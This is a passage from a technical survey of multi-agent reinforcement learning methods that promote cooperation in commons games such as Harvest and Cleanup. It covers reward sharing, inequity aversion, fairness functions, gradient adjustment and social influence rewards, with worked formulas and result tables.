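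In D3C, agents cannot refuse a share of another agent's reward. When rewards can be negative, a penalized agent could therefore pass part of its penalty on to the others. In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) let two agents trade shares in each other's rewards only when both agree.

They tested several versions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. When the players could decide at every step whether to pool their rewards, they learned to defect and not to share. When they could trade 50% stakes in each other's rewards, they defected at first but learned to cooperate after a long time. With 10% stakes, they ended up keeping about 40% of their own rewards.

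The calculation used for the apple also shows when cooperation is the better choice here. A player that keeps a share $s$ of its own reward gets $-3(1-s)$ for defecting against a cooperator, compared with −1 for cooperating. Against a defector, it gets $-3s$ for cooperating and −2 for defecting. In both cases, cooperation is better if $s$ is below 2/3. The traders sold more of their rewards than they needed to reach this threshold.

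Trading probably worked where pooling failed because a player cannot take back a stake it has sold unless the other player agrees, whereas it can refuse to pool its reward on the same step that it defects. Kölle and colleagues also had two agents choose their stakes at the start of each episode on a small Cleanup map. The agents divided the work, but it was unclear whether the result was stable. The researchers did not test trading with a resource that can run out.

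### Access to rewards and binding promises

Every method in this family needs either access to other agents' rewards or enforceable transfers. A prosocial agent, or one with a target angle, must know the other agents' rewards. With D3C, every agent must broadcast its reward to the whole group during training. Outside a simulation, rival owners may refuse to share their agents' rewards.

An owner may also have no reason to build an agent that cares about others. Willis and colleagues (2023) argue that a prosocial reward adds a motive that the game does not reward, so a self-interested owner may be better off without it. They propose that agents agree once, before the game, to transfer part of their actual rewards to each other. All of them can gain if this stops them from overharvesting.

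But each agent would gain even more if all the others signed the agreement and it didn't. Suppose six of the seven agents in the orchard exchange rewards, each keeping less than 0.43 of its own, while the seventh keeps everything it earns. The six leave the apple whose removal loses the group three units of reward. The seventh still gains 0.57 by eating it, and each of the six loses 0.43.

The agreement therefore has to include everyone and be binding, and Willis and colleagues leave open how to enforce it. In a later paper, they suggest that nations could exchange part of their fishing profits, so that each would lose income if another's stocks declined. Such an agreement would also have to prevent cheating, since a nation that hid part of its catch would keep all the profit from that part.

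## Penalties for unequal outcomes

An agreement to share rewards gives its members no way to respond to an agent that keeps everything it earns. Penalizing agents for earning less than others gives them a reason to respond, because they can close the gap by fining whoever is ahead. Adding a penalty for earning more than others gives agents a reason to hold back. Both penalties depend only on how the agents' rewards compare, so nobody has to calculate the harm an action does.

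### Envy and guilt

In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a formula for people who dislike unequal outcomes. If player $i$ in a group of $N$ earns $r_i$, its utility is

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\,0).$$

The weight $\alpha$ scales the penalty for earning less than others, and $\beta$ scales the penalty for earning more. Hughes and colleagues describe the two penalties as simple models of envy and guilt. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a player who earns 6 while two others earn 10 and 4 loses 2 through envy and 0.5 through guilt, leaving a utility of 3.5.

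Fehr and Schmidt assume that $\beta$ is no larger than $\alpha$ and is below 1. At $\beta = 1$, a player ahead of a single opponent would throw away a dollar just to reduce the lead, which they find implausible. They set no upper limit on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 4$, a player who is behind would give up a dollar to reduce the opponent's payoff by 1.25 dollars.

Fehr and Schmidt then apply the formula to public goods games, in which players choose how much to put into a pot that pays out to everyone. Guilt encourages people to contribute, but contributors also end up with less than anyone who puts in nothing. In most of the experiments they reviewed, a dollar in the pot returned at most 50 cents to each player. They prove that under those conditions nobody contributes once committed free riders make up more than about a quarter of the group.

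The prediction changes if players can pay to punish one another. A single player with enough guilt to contribute and enough envy to punish free riders can then make everyone contribute. The experiments fit this pattern. Without punishment, 73% of people contributed nothing in the final round, whereas in an experiment with punishment about 80% contributed everything they had.

### Comparing rewards over time

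Agents in Harvest eat at different moments, so a comparison of single steps would say little about who is doing better. Hughes and colleagues therefore keep a running total of each agent's rewards in which older rewards gradually fade:

$$e^i_t = \gamma\lambda\, e^i_{t-1} + r^i_t.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ controls how fast old rewards fade. The social term consists of Fehr and Schmidt's two penalties, with the totals $e^i_t$ and $e^j_t$ in place of $r_i$ and $r_j$. The researchers got their strongest results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

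Suppose all seven agents in the orchard have equal totals and one of them eats an apple. It is now one apple ahead of everyone else and pays $\beta$. On the next step its lead has shrunk to $\gamma\lambda$, so it pays $\beta\gamma\lambda$, and so on. If nobody else eats, and ignoring discounting, it pays a total of

$$\beta\left(1 + \gamma\lambda + (\gamma\lambda)^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{\beta}{1-\gamma\lambda}.$$

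If taking an apple deprives the group of three future apples, the agent that takes it still gains 0.57 net. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty exceeds this gain only if $\gamma\lambda$ is above about 0.91.

| $\gamma\lambda$ | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total penalty for one apple | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Net gain from the apple that costs three | 0.32 | 0.07 | −0.14 | −0.43 | −1.93 |
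| Net gain from a harmless apple | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0 | −1.50 |

In this example, $\gamma\lambda$ must be between about 0.91 and 0.95 for guilt to deter the agent from eating the damaging apple but not the harmless one. Above 0.95, the agent would lose by eating even a harmless apple.

The range is narrow because the penalty depends on the agent's lead over the others, not on the damage to the stock. If all seven agents eat an apple at the same moment, no agent is ahead, so none is penalized, even if those were the last seven apples on the map.

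### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with guilt or envy in both games. In Cleanup, guilt greatly increased the collective return. Two of the five agents consistently cleaned up large amounts of waste, and the agents did not need to use fines. Envy did not improve cooperation in Cleanup.

In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement. Envy raised apple consumption and sustainability much more, even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent fined the others when they took too much.

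The size of the fine helps to explain how one agent can police four others. A hit reduces the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. In a group of five, taking the apple that loses the group three others gives the taker a net gain of 0.4, so a 0.8% risk of a fine cancels the gain.

The envious agent also needs a reason to accept the fine. With $\alpha = 5$, an agent that is level with three others and behind a fourth loses 1.25 reward per step for each apple of that gap. A successful hit removes the gap, but the fine puts the agent one apple behind the other three, which lowers its reward by 3.75 per step. It therefore gains from a hit once the fourth agent is a little more than three apples ahead. A fast harvester soon builds up such a lead, but so does an agent that finds a dense patch by chance and harvests it carefully.

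Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference between the games to what an agent learns from each penalty. In Cleanup, a guilty agent soon learns that cleaning reduces its penalty, because cleaning produces apples for the others to eat. In Harvest, the link between guilt and restraint is much noisier, since it depends on an arrangement of apples that changes quickly. A fine for overharvesting, by contrast, arrives at the right time and place. In Cleanup, fining an agent that doesn't clean doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

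Timing mattered in both games. Delaying the guilt penalty in Cleanup removed its benefit, just as delaying the envy penalty did in Harvest.

A short calculation in their appendix gives another reason. Suppose defecting earns $d$ in the short term and cooperating earns a smaller amount, $c$. In a large group where a fraction $q$ cooperates, guilt reduces the defector's reward by $\beta q(d-c)$. Cooperating becomes better only if $\beta q$ is greater than 1, so guilt works only if there are already enough cooperators. The researchers argue that early learning produces enough cooperators in Cleanup, but in Harvest it produces defectors, whom envious agents can then punish.

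The calculation treats the game as a single step, where a weight of 0.05 could never be enough because $q$ cannot exceed 1. Over many steps the penalties add up and raise the effective weight to $\beta/(1-\gamma\lambda)$. This exceeds 1 only when $\gamma\lambda$ exceeds 0.95, at which point, as in the table, the agent also stops gaining from harmless apples.

### The cost of fines

Envy protected the apples, but Hughes and colleagues call the resulting cooperation grossly inefficient and report that the groups lost "huge amounts of collective resource" to fines. Each hit has to save 51 apples to offset the reward it removes. Losses would be small if the threat of a fine were enough to deter overharvesting, but these agents kept using the beam.

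Envy can also be purely destructive. In a small test game, two agents collected apples in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The agent in the poorer room could press a button that removed all the uncollected apples from the richer room. Selfish agents never pressed it because they gained nothing from it, but envious agents did. In a companion game, guilty agents used a button to give their own apples away.

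Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilty agents have a different weakness, which is that others can exploit them. In Cleanup, guilt worked only when a large proportion of the group had it, because a selfish agent can eat the apples while guilty agents clean. This matches Fehr and Schmidt's prediction that a minority of free riders can end cooperation when nobody can punish them. Hughes and colleagues add that their agents react to outcomes and make no predictions, which is a problem in highly random games. An agent that falls behind through bad luck receives the same penalty as one whose neighbours have taken too much.

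### When agents cannot earn the same

A penalty for unequal rewards relies on the assumption that equal behaviour leads to equal rewards. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) tested such a penalty in a version of Harvest where this assumption is false, because five of the ten agents earned 0.5 per apple and the other five earned 1.5. The agents learned by deep Q-learning and could fire a time-out beam but not issue fines.

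With the penalties for envy and guilt, the low-reward agents fell behind however they behaved, and eventually stopped moving. The harvest was sustainable, but only the high-reward half of the group was still collecting apples.

Social value orientation with a 45° target, which also rewards equality, caused a different problem. Low-reward and high-reward agents fired the beam equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time off the map. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents were targeting them, since removing a high-reward agent narrows the gap in rewards.

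Their remedy is to measure each agent against its own record. If $m^i$ and $M^i$ are the lowest and highest running totals that agent $i$ has had so far, the comparison replaces $e^i_t$ with

$$\frac{e^i_t - m^i}{M^i - m^i}.$$

An agent with a total of 1 on a range from 0 to 2 then counts as equal to one with a total of 3 on a range from 0 to 6. Demir and colleagues also let the weight of the social term vary by agent, so that agents with more influence on the environment can face larger penalties.

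In Harvest with unequal apple rewards, the adjusted penalties kept both types of agent active and reduced the use of the beam. However, an agent may have a low maximum either because its apples are worth less or because others have kept it away from the trees. The formula does not distinguish between these cases, so it can hide the exclusion that a fairness penalty might be expected to correct.

Demir and colleagues also relaxed the requirement that every agent constantly know everyone's rewards. In their version, an agent gets up-to-date reward totals only from agents it can see, which also pass on the latest totals they have for agents out of its view. Agents must still share information about their rewards. Mohamed and colleagues had agents estimate one another's rewards instead, but when agents had only a partial view, the penalty based on these estimates did no better than selfish PPO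 in Commons Harvest.

### Combining altruism with fairness

Altruistic agents can raise the total harvest while a few of them take most of it. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) tries to avoid this by combining altruism and fairness in one formula. The only other social reward it compares against is Hughes and colleagues' 2018 penalty. The paper appeared online in July 2026 but carries a 2022 conference notice.

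The formula is a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which economists use to describe how far one quantity can make up for another. For two agents with positive returns, it is

$$u_i = \left(w R_i^{\rho} + (1-w) R_j^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

Here $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the two agents' discounted returns from the current step onwards, and $w$ is the weight on the agent's own return. Training uses $u_i$ in place of the agent's own return. The agent therefore learns from the rewards that follow its action, whereas Hughes and colleagues' penalty compares rewards that agents have already collected. Computing $u_i$ requires the other agent's rewards for the rest of the episode.

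The exponent $\rho$ controls fairness. In a CES function, agents ignore inequality when $\rho = 1$, which makes the formula a plain weighted sum, although Wei and colleagues write that this happens when $\rho = 0$. The table shows the value of two ways to divide the same total between two agents with equal weight.

| $\rho$ | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 (limit) | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns of 5 and 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
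| Returns of 2 and 8 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.1 |

As $\rho$ approaches 0, the function becomes the geometric mean, which already favours equality. As $\rho$ falls towards minus infinity, only the worse-off agent's return counts. The researchers' results in Cleanup fit this reading, since equality rose as they lowered $\rho$ from 1 to −0.2, including while $\rho$ was above 0.

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* uses an objective equivalent to the geometric mean when agents are fully altruistic. Seven agents trained this way in Cleanup ate about 120 apples per episode. When they maximised the plain sum instead, they ate about 40, and only two learned to harvest.

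Wei and colleagues tested their formula in Harvest with two agents, setting $w = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.6$. Collective return here is the reward per step.

| Reward used in training | Collective return | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Average of both agents' rewards | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Own reward only | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.43 | 0.93 |

Agents with the combined reward harvested at an almost constant rate throughout the episode, while the other agents had nearly emptied the map by the end. But the comparison used the same random seed for every method, so it does not show how much the results vary between runs.

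Most of the benefit in Harvest seems to have come from altruism. With $w = 0.3$, the formula gives an agent's partner's return more than twice the weight of the agent's own. When the researchers raised $w$, the harvest again fell from its peak during training. In groups of five, varying $\rho$ between 1 and −1 made no significant difference. At −10 the harvest improved but still declined during training. The researchers suggest that fairness adds little in Harvest because equality is easy to achieve there. Even selfish agents scored 0.99 for equality.

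Fairness had a larger effect in Cleanup, where Wei and colleagues ran ten trials per method with two agents. In a difficult version, where the cleaning beam failed half the time, both agents learned to clean in nine of ten trials with the combined reward, two with inequity aversion, and none with the selfish or averaged rewards. Collective return per step was 0.31 with the combined reward, 0.18 with the averaged reward, and 0.14 with inequity aversion.

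### Counting an agent's effect on the environment

Two agents can earn the same reward even if one cleaned the river and the other only ate. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023), in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore adjust the comparison for what each agent did. Their method, EMuReL, multiplies agent $j$'s running total by an estimate $d^{ij}_t$ of its impact, between 0 and 1. Agent $i$'s guilt penalty becomes

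$$-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e^i_t - d^{ij}_t e^j_t,\,0).$$

To estimate agent $j$'s impact, agent $i$ uses a neural network that predicts features of its current view from its previous view and everyone's actions. It makes the prediction once with agent $j$ and once without, and a bigger difference between the two means a bigger impact. If agent $i$ has a total of 2 and agent $j$ has a total of 3 with an impact of 0.5, agent $j$'s total counts as only $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. Agent $i$ is then penalized for being 0.5 ahead, even though it is 1 behind.

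In Harvest, four agents trained with A3C and EMuReL earned an average collective reward of 685.5 over five runs. Selfish agents, which had no social term in their reward, earned 622.2, agents with ordinary guilt 494.7, and agents rewarded for influencing one another's actions 475.5. EMuReL outperformed ordinary guilt by 39%, but selfish agents by only 10%. With PPO, all four methods performed almost identically.

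The idea suits Cleanup better than Harvest, because the agents with the greatest impact in Cleanup are the ones that clean. In Harvest, an agent can change its surroundings most by stripping a patch. The impact estimate measures the size of a change but not whether it was good or bad, so it can reduce others' guilt towards an agent that overharvests. EMuReL also needs more information than the original penalty, since each agent must know everyone's actions as well as their rewards.

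### Adjusting gradients when interests conflict

Kim and Sycara's method, FCGrad, leaves rewards unchanged and alters how each agent learns from them. Each agent estimates one gradient for its own return and another for the group's average return. If the two gradients don't conflict, the agent follows a weighted average of them. If they conflict, it follows the gradient of whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other return.

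Suppose a policy has two adjustable numbers, the agent's own gradient is (2, 1) and the group's is (−1, 1). Their inner product is −1, so they conflict. If the agent is earning less than the group average, the adjusted step is

$$(2,1) - \frac{-1}{2}(-1,1) = (1.5,\,1.5).$$

This step still improves the agent's own return. Its inner product with the group's gradient is 0, so a small enough step leaves the group's average return almost unchanged. An agent with an above-average return would instead adjust the group's gradient, improving the average return with almost no loss in its own.

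Kim and Sycara tested FCGrad in Harvest with four agents, two of which started near the apples and two farther away. FCGrad achieved the highest average return and the highest return for the worst-off agent. The table gives Gini coefficients, so lower figures mean more equal outcomes.

| Training method | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0.136 | 0.522 |
| Group's average reward | 0.182 | 0.558 |
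| Inequity aversion | 0.087 | 0.536 |
| FCGrad | 0.093 | 0.223 |

Inequity aversion gave the most equal result in Harvest, but its returns were poor. It also did not clearly outperform selfish learning in Harvest in the earlier comparisons by Wei and colleagues and by Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi's figure of 494.7 is for guilt alone, but they also trained agents in Harvest with envy alone, which worked best there for Hughes and colleagues. The three comparisons suggest that the benefit of inequity aversion depends heavily on the set-up.

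Kim and Sycara prove that a small enough FCGrad step reduces neither the agent's own return nor the group's average. This guarantee also limits the method. In the bay, where a boat's only choice is how often to take the extra fish, the gradient of its own return is 0.6 and the gradient of the group's average is −0.2. These point in opposite directions, so removing the conflict leaves a step of zero, and a boat that already takes the fish will keep taking it. FCGrad can find forms of restraint that don't reduce the agent's long-run return, but in principle it can't train an agent to take a lasting loss for the group's benefit.

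A second proof shows that each agent's return converges to the group average if conflicts keep recurring during training, though the researchers acknowledge that they may not. However, FCGrad needs less information than an inequality penalty. To compute both gradients, an agent needs its own reward and the group's average, whereas Hughes and colleagues' agents need a separate running total for every other agent.

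## Social terms that do not need others' rewards

Some agents can observe others' behaviour but not their rewards, as boats in a bay can watch one another fish but cannot read one another's accounts. An agent with this behaviour access can reward itself for changing what others do, or estimate how well they are doing from what happens to them.

### Rewarding influence

Jaques and colleagues, in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an agent a bonus when its action changes what other agents are likely to do. The social term is $\beta c^i_t$, where $\beta$ is a weight and

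$$c^i_t = \sum_{j\neq i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[\,p(a^j_t \mid a^i_t, o^j_t)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a} p(a^j_t \mid \tilde a, o^j_t)\,p(\tilde a \mid o^j_t)\right].$$

The expression before the double bar gives the probabilities of agent $j$'s actions after what agent $i$ actually did. The sum after it averages those probabilities over every action $\tilde a$ that agent $i$ could have taken, weighted by how likely each was. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

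$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_a p(a) \ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

Suppose an agent is equally likely to walk towards a patch of apples or to stand still. A neighbour heads for the patch with probability 0.8 if the agent walks and 0.2 if it stands still, which averages 0.5. If the agent walks, its influence is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19.$$

Standing still has the same influence here. If the neighbour ignored the agent, both actions would have an influence of 0. Walking would also have an influence of 0 if the agent always walked, because its action would then carry no information.

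This calculation does not use the neighbour's reward. If the neighbour left with probability 0.8 when the agent fired the fining beam and 0.2 when it did not, firing would also earn 0.19. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others in a non-cooperative way, and that the effect on cooperation may depend on the game and on how heavily the agent weights influence.

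In the experiments, influence often did help others. One agent in Cleanup learned to move only when it was going to an apple, so a neighbour could learn from its movements about apples outside the neighbour's own view. In a small test game, an agent could free another from a box or keep eating apples that never ran out. Selfish agents never opened the box, while agents rewarded for influence opened it in 88% of episodes.

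Similar signalling appeared in Harvest, where its value is less clear because agents that find apples more easily can also exhaust them sooner. The paper infers cooperation from higher collective reward and does not report the remaining stock.

### Predicting how others will react

An agent needs the other agents' policies to calculate influence exactly. The basic version gives agents direct access to these policies during training and divides the group into influencers, which act first, and agents that respond.

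A version for independent agents replaces the policies with a learned model. Each agent trains a network to predict everyone's next action from their previous actions and its own view of the map. It then uses the model to estimate how the others would have reacted if it had acted differently. It earns the bonus only for agents it can see, because predictions about the rest are less reliable.

In another version, agents send one another messages and earn the bonus when a message changes what a listener does. Listeners learn to act from their environment reward alone, so they have no reason to react to useless messages. In Harvest, agents that reacted more to messages tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.34. But a message can help its listener and still harm the group, for example by leading the listener to the last apple in a patch.

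The table gives collective rewards for groups of five.

| Training method | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 485 | 89 |
| Inequity aversion | 750 | 275 |
| Influence, reading others' policies | 1,073 | 190 |
| Influence through messages | 951 | 166 |
| Influence, with a learned model of others | 588 | 392 |

In Harvest, only the versions of influence that read other agents' policies beat inequity aversion, although Jaques and colleagues emphasise that influence did so without access to other agents' rewards. The learned-model version, the one suited to decentralized training, earned 21% more than selfish agents but less than agents with inequity aversion.

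The researchers also discarded Harvest runs in which an agent never learned to collect apples. These runs score very well because one fewer agent is harvesting, so including them would have made failed learning look like cooperation.

Later tests in Harvest did not find the same benefit. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi found that agents rewarded for influence earned less than selfish agents with A3C and about the same with PPO. In *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Heemskerk (2020) tested intrinsic rewards in both games with PPO, including a new combination of curiosity and empowerment, the family of rewards that includes social influence. Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that these rewards changed the results, and PPO failed altogether in Harvest. Heemskerk did not tune the training settings, whereas Jaques and colleagues searched over many, so Heemskerk's results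 are weak evidence against influence, but they do suggest that the method needs careful tuning.

### Judging others by one's own experience

An agent that has eaten apples knows what an apple is worth to it. When it watches another agent eat one, it can assume that the apple is worth the same to that agent. Mohamed and colleagues build a social term from this assumption in four steps:

1. Agent $i$ trains a reward model on its own experience. The model predicts the agent's reward from its observation, its action and its next observation.
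2. The agent runs the same model on agent $j$'s observation, action and next observation. The result, $\hat r^{ij}_t$, is what agent $i$ would have expected to earn in agent $j$'s place.
3. It adds these estimates into a fading running total for each agent, as in Hughes and colleagues' penalty.
4. It puts the totals into an ordinary social term in place of the true ones.

The second step works because each observation is centred on the agent that makes it, so eating an apple looks much the same in everyone's data. Agents also keep retraining the model on their own past rewards. Otherwise, an agent that had settled into cleaning the river would forget what eating an apple looks like.

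The researchers tried three social terms: a benevolent term, which rewards an agent in proportion to the others' average total; social value orientation; and the inequity-aversion penalties for being ahead or behind. They also compared two places to put the estimates.

In the reward version, the agent adds the social term to its reward and learns as usual. The update version leaves the reward alone and changes how strongly each action is reinforced. Normally that depends on the agent's own advantage. The update version adds a similar score for every other agent, built from

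$$\hat r^{ij}_t + \gamma V^i(o^j_{t+1}) - V^i(o^j_t),$$

where $V^i$ is agent $i$'s own estimate of the return that follows an observation. The score is positive if agent $j$ has ended up in a better position than agent $i$ would have expected, and it also includes discounted changes at later steps. With the benevolent term, the strength of the update is

$$\Psi^i_t = q^{ii}_t + \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} q^{ij}_t,$$

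where $q^{ii}_t$ is the agent's own advantage and $q^{ij}_t$ is its score for agent $j$, both rescaled to a common range.

Suppose an agent eats the last apple in a patch. Its own score is +1, but the others face a poorer map and their scores average −0.6. With $\alpha = 2$, the total is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the agent becomes less likely to do this again. In effect, the agent fills in the missing gradient term with its own estimates. The result is not the exact gradient of any fixed social objective, because the agent learned $V^i$ from its own observations and rewards.

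### Restraint without seeing rewards

Mohamed and colleagues tested these methods in Escape Room, Clean Up and Commons Harvest. They chose the settings using three random seeds, then retrained each method on eight new ones. All agents used PPO, and in the main experiments they saw the whole map. For comparison, the researchers gave some agents the other agents' true rewards.

Commons Harvest had seven agents, a fining beam and episodes of 1,000 steps.

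| Social term | Collective return | Poorest agent's return | Average step at which agents ate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 211 | 27.9 | 46 |
| None, own reward rescaled | 302 | 31.2 | 108 |
| Benevolent, estimated rewards, in the update | 416 | 8.5 | 195 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 657 | 0.6 | 195 |
| Social value orientation, true rewards | 744 | 3.2 | 349 |
| Inequity aversion, estimated rewards, in the reward | 271 | 0.3 | 77 |
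| Inequity aversion, true rewards | −1,935 | −771 | 88 |

With estimated rewards, benevolent agents earned about twice as much as selfish ones and ate their apples four times later on average, so they learned some restraint without seeing anyone else's reward. Their average eating time, step 195, was still early compared with about 500 for steady eating.

Part of the improvement may come from rescaling each agent's own reward. A control that did only this reached 302, and its 95% interval (238 to 366) overlaps with that of the benevolent agents (330 to 502). The benevolent agents collected more apples overall, but their poorest agent got only 8.5, compared with 31.2 for the control and 27.9 for selfish agents.

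True rewards raised production further but made this problem worse. In the benevolent group with a return of 657, one agent collected about 560, while the other six averaged about 16 each, roughly half of what a selfish agent earned.

The researchers suggest that estimates lagged behind true rewards because the reward model learned poorly in this game. It used visual features that the agent had learned for choosing actions, not for recognising rewards. Fines also dominated its training because it learned by reducing squared errors, so misjudging a fine of 50 by 5 counted 25 times as much as missing an apple entirely.

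Inequity aversion with true rewards failed badly, with a collective return below zero. Only fines can make the return negative, so the agents must have been firing at one another. The result varied enormously between seeds, but envy again did not produce the benefit that Hughes and colleagues found.

### Who cleans the river

In Clean Up, agents with estimated rewards came closer to those with true rewards. These are the results for groups of five:

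| Social term | Collective return | Poorest agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolent, estimated rewards, in the update | 1,286 | 83 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion, estimated rewards with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |

The benevolent agents with true rewards produced the most apples, but they split into eaters and cleaners. The two lowest earners did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. With inequity aversion, estimated rewards and an added look-ahead, the group produced about 12% fewer apples and divided them almost equally. The agents shared the cleaning a little less evenly than the apples. The two lowest earners did 51% of it, while an equal share would have been 40%.

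An even split did not always cost so little:

| Agents | Benevolent, true rewards | Poorest agent | Inequity aversion, estimates and look-ahead | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,010 | 0 | 664 | 160 |
| 5 | 1,530 | 0 | 1,353 | 252 |
| 7 | 2,609 | 0 | 1,006 | 100 |

The more equal groups produced 34% less with three agents and 61% less with seven. Inequity aversion also worked better for three agents when it used true rewards instead of estimates. With true rewards, the group produced 820 apples and the poorest agent got 216.

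In Escape Room, some agents always have to take a loss. With five agents, three must pull the lever and lose 1 each so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each, which makes the best possible total 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Selfish agents earned about zero. Benevolent agents with estimated rewards averaged 15.7. Agents with inequity aversion and the look-ahead reached 17, but the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode.

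Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave each agent a long-term record of everyone's estimated returns and reduced the reward of agents that had been ahead. With inequity aversion, each of the five agents escaped in some episodes, and the worst-off agent went from losing 1 per episode to gaining 1.3. The total fell to 13.1 because the agents chose independently whether to pull. Each pulled at the first step with probability 0.35, so exactly three pulled only $10 \times 0.35^3 \times 0.65^2 \approx 18\%$ of the time. More accurate estimates of past returns would not fix this. A shared signal like the one in Danassis and colleagues' fishery might, but Mohamed and colleagues did not test one.

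### When looking ahead helps

A running total counts only the rewards an agent has already received. In Clean Up, this makes an agent that has just eaten look far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner. Agents respond to a strong penalty for being ahead by not eating. In the tuning runs with true rewards, groups under a strong penalty harvested nothing, so the experiments had to use a weak one.

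The look-ahead adds what each agent can expect to earn next. If $e^{ij}_t$ is agent $i$'s running total for agent $j$, the comparison uses

$$x^{ij}_t = e^{ij}_t + \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,\gamma\,V^i(o^j_{t+1}).$$

The fraction puts the expected return on the same scale as the running total, in which $\lambda$ controls how quickly old rewards fade. Suppose the eater has a running total of 4 and the cleaner has 0, while their scaled expected returns are 1 and 3. Adding these returns shrinks the gap from 4 to 5 − 3 = 2, so the eater has less reason to stop.

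In Clean Up, the look-ahead doubled the collective return of inequity-averse agents that used estimates of others' rewards. With it, they outperformed agents that used true rewards, but those agents had no look-ahead in that comparison. The look-ahead may therefore explain the difference, rather than any advantage of estimates over true rewards.

When each agent saw only a window of 15 by 15 cells, the same addition was ruinous. The table gives collective returns in Clean Up for agents without memory:

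| Inequity aversion with | No look-ahead | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rewards | 111 | 0 |
| True rewards | 573 | 0 |

The reward estimates still had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards, but $V^i$ caused trouble. Agent $i$ has learned to evaluate the whole map, which is what agent $j$'s observation contains under a full view. With a small window, agent $j$'s observation may show a place that agent $i$ has never seen from that position. Agent $i$ then misjudges agent $j$'s prospects and reacts to a nonexistent lead.

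The update version with the benevolent term also uses $V^i$, but it still worked. An error in $V^i$ adds noise to the update, whereas in the reward version it can create a constant penalty for eating. The update version earned about 1,280 in Clean Up and 646 in Commons Harvest, where selfish agents earned 187. The Harvest figure is not comparable with the earlier 416 because the researchers retuned these agents and trained them for longer.

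Memory raised the benevolent agents' return in Clean Up to 1,725 but lowered it in Harvest to 482. Doubling the training time in Harvest did not help them, but benevolent agents with true rewards kept improving. In one of the settings with true rewards, even the poorest agent did better than in any group that used estimates.

### What agents must still share

During training, these agents need everyone's observations and actions, though not one another's rewards. In the tests where each agent saw only a small window of the map, the shared observations included areas it could not see itself. A company that won't reveal its cars' objectives may be just as unwilling to share their camera recordings. The learned-model version of social influence needs less information, because each agent uses only its own view and the others' actions.

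The estimates match the true rewards only if all agents value the same events in the same way. A fisher who sells only cod would see no value in a neighbour's herring, and would ignore the harm done by scaring the herring away. Mohamed and colleagues tested a milder case in Clean Up, where two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. The poorest agent was still better off when agents used estimates than when they used true rewards. Under inequity aversion, for example, it got 224 with estimates and 117 with true rewards. But even the agents that could see the difference in value did not act on it, so the test cannot show how much harm a wrong assumption would do.

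The update version also weakens as groups grow, because it averages the scores of all the other agents. If an action lowers one neighbour's score by 1, the average falls by 0.25 in a group of five but only 0.09 in a group of twelve. In Escape Room, benevolent agents using this version reached 69% of the best possible return with ten agents but 0% with twelve. The reward version with inequity aversion still reached the best possible return with twelve.

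Commons Harvest was harder, and with nine agents nearly every social term led to heavy losses from fines, whether the agents used true or estimated rewards. Benevolent agents had earned twice the return of selfish agents in a group of seven, but averaged −3,770 in the group of nine. Larger groups also need more computation, because every agent evaluates every other agent's experience at each step.

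### Imagining a group of copies

An agent can also do without information about others' outcomes by asking how its own policy would fare against itself. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, call this introspection. If $U_i$ is the agent's payoff against its actual partner and $S_i$ is its payoff against a copy of itself, it learns from

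$$R_i = (1-w)\,U_i + w\,S_i,$$

where $w$ is the level of introspection. (The published equation has the two weights the other way round, but the discussion of the results treats a higher weight as more introspection.)

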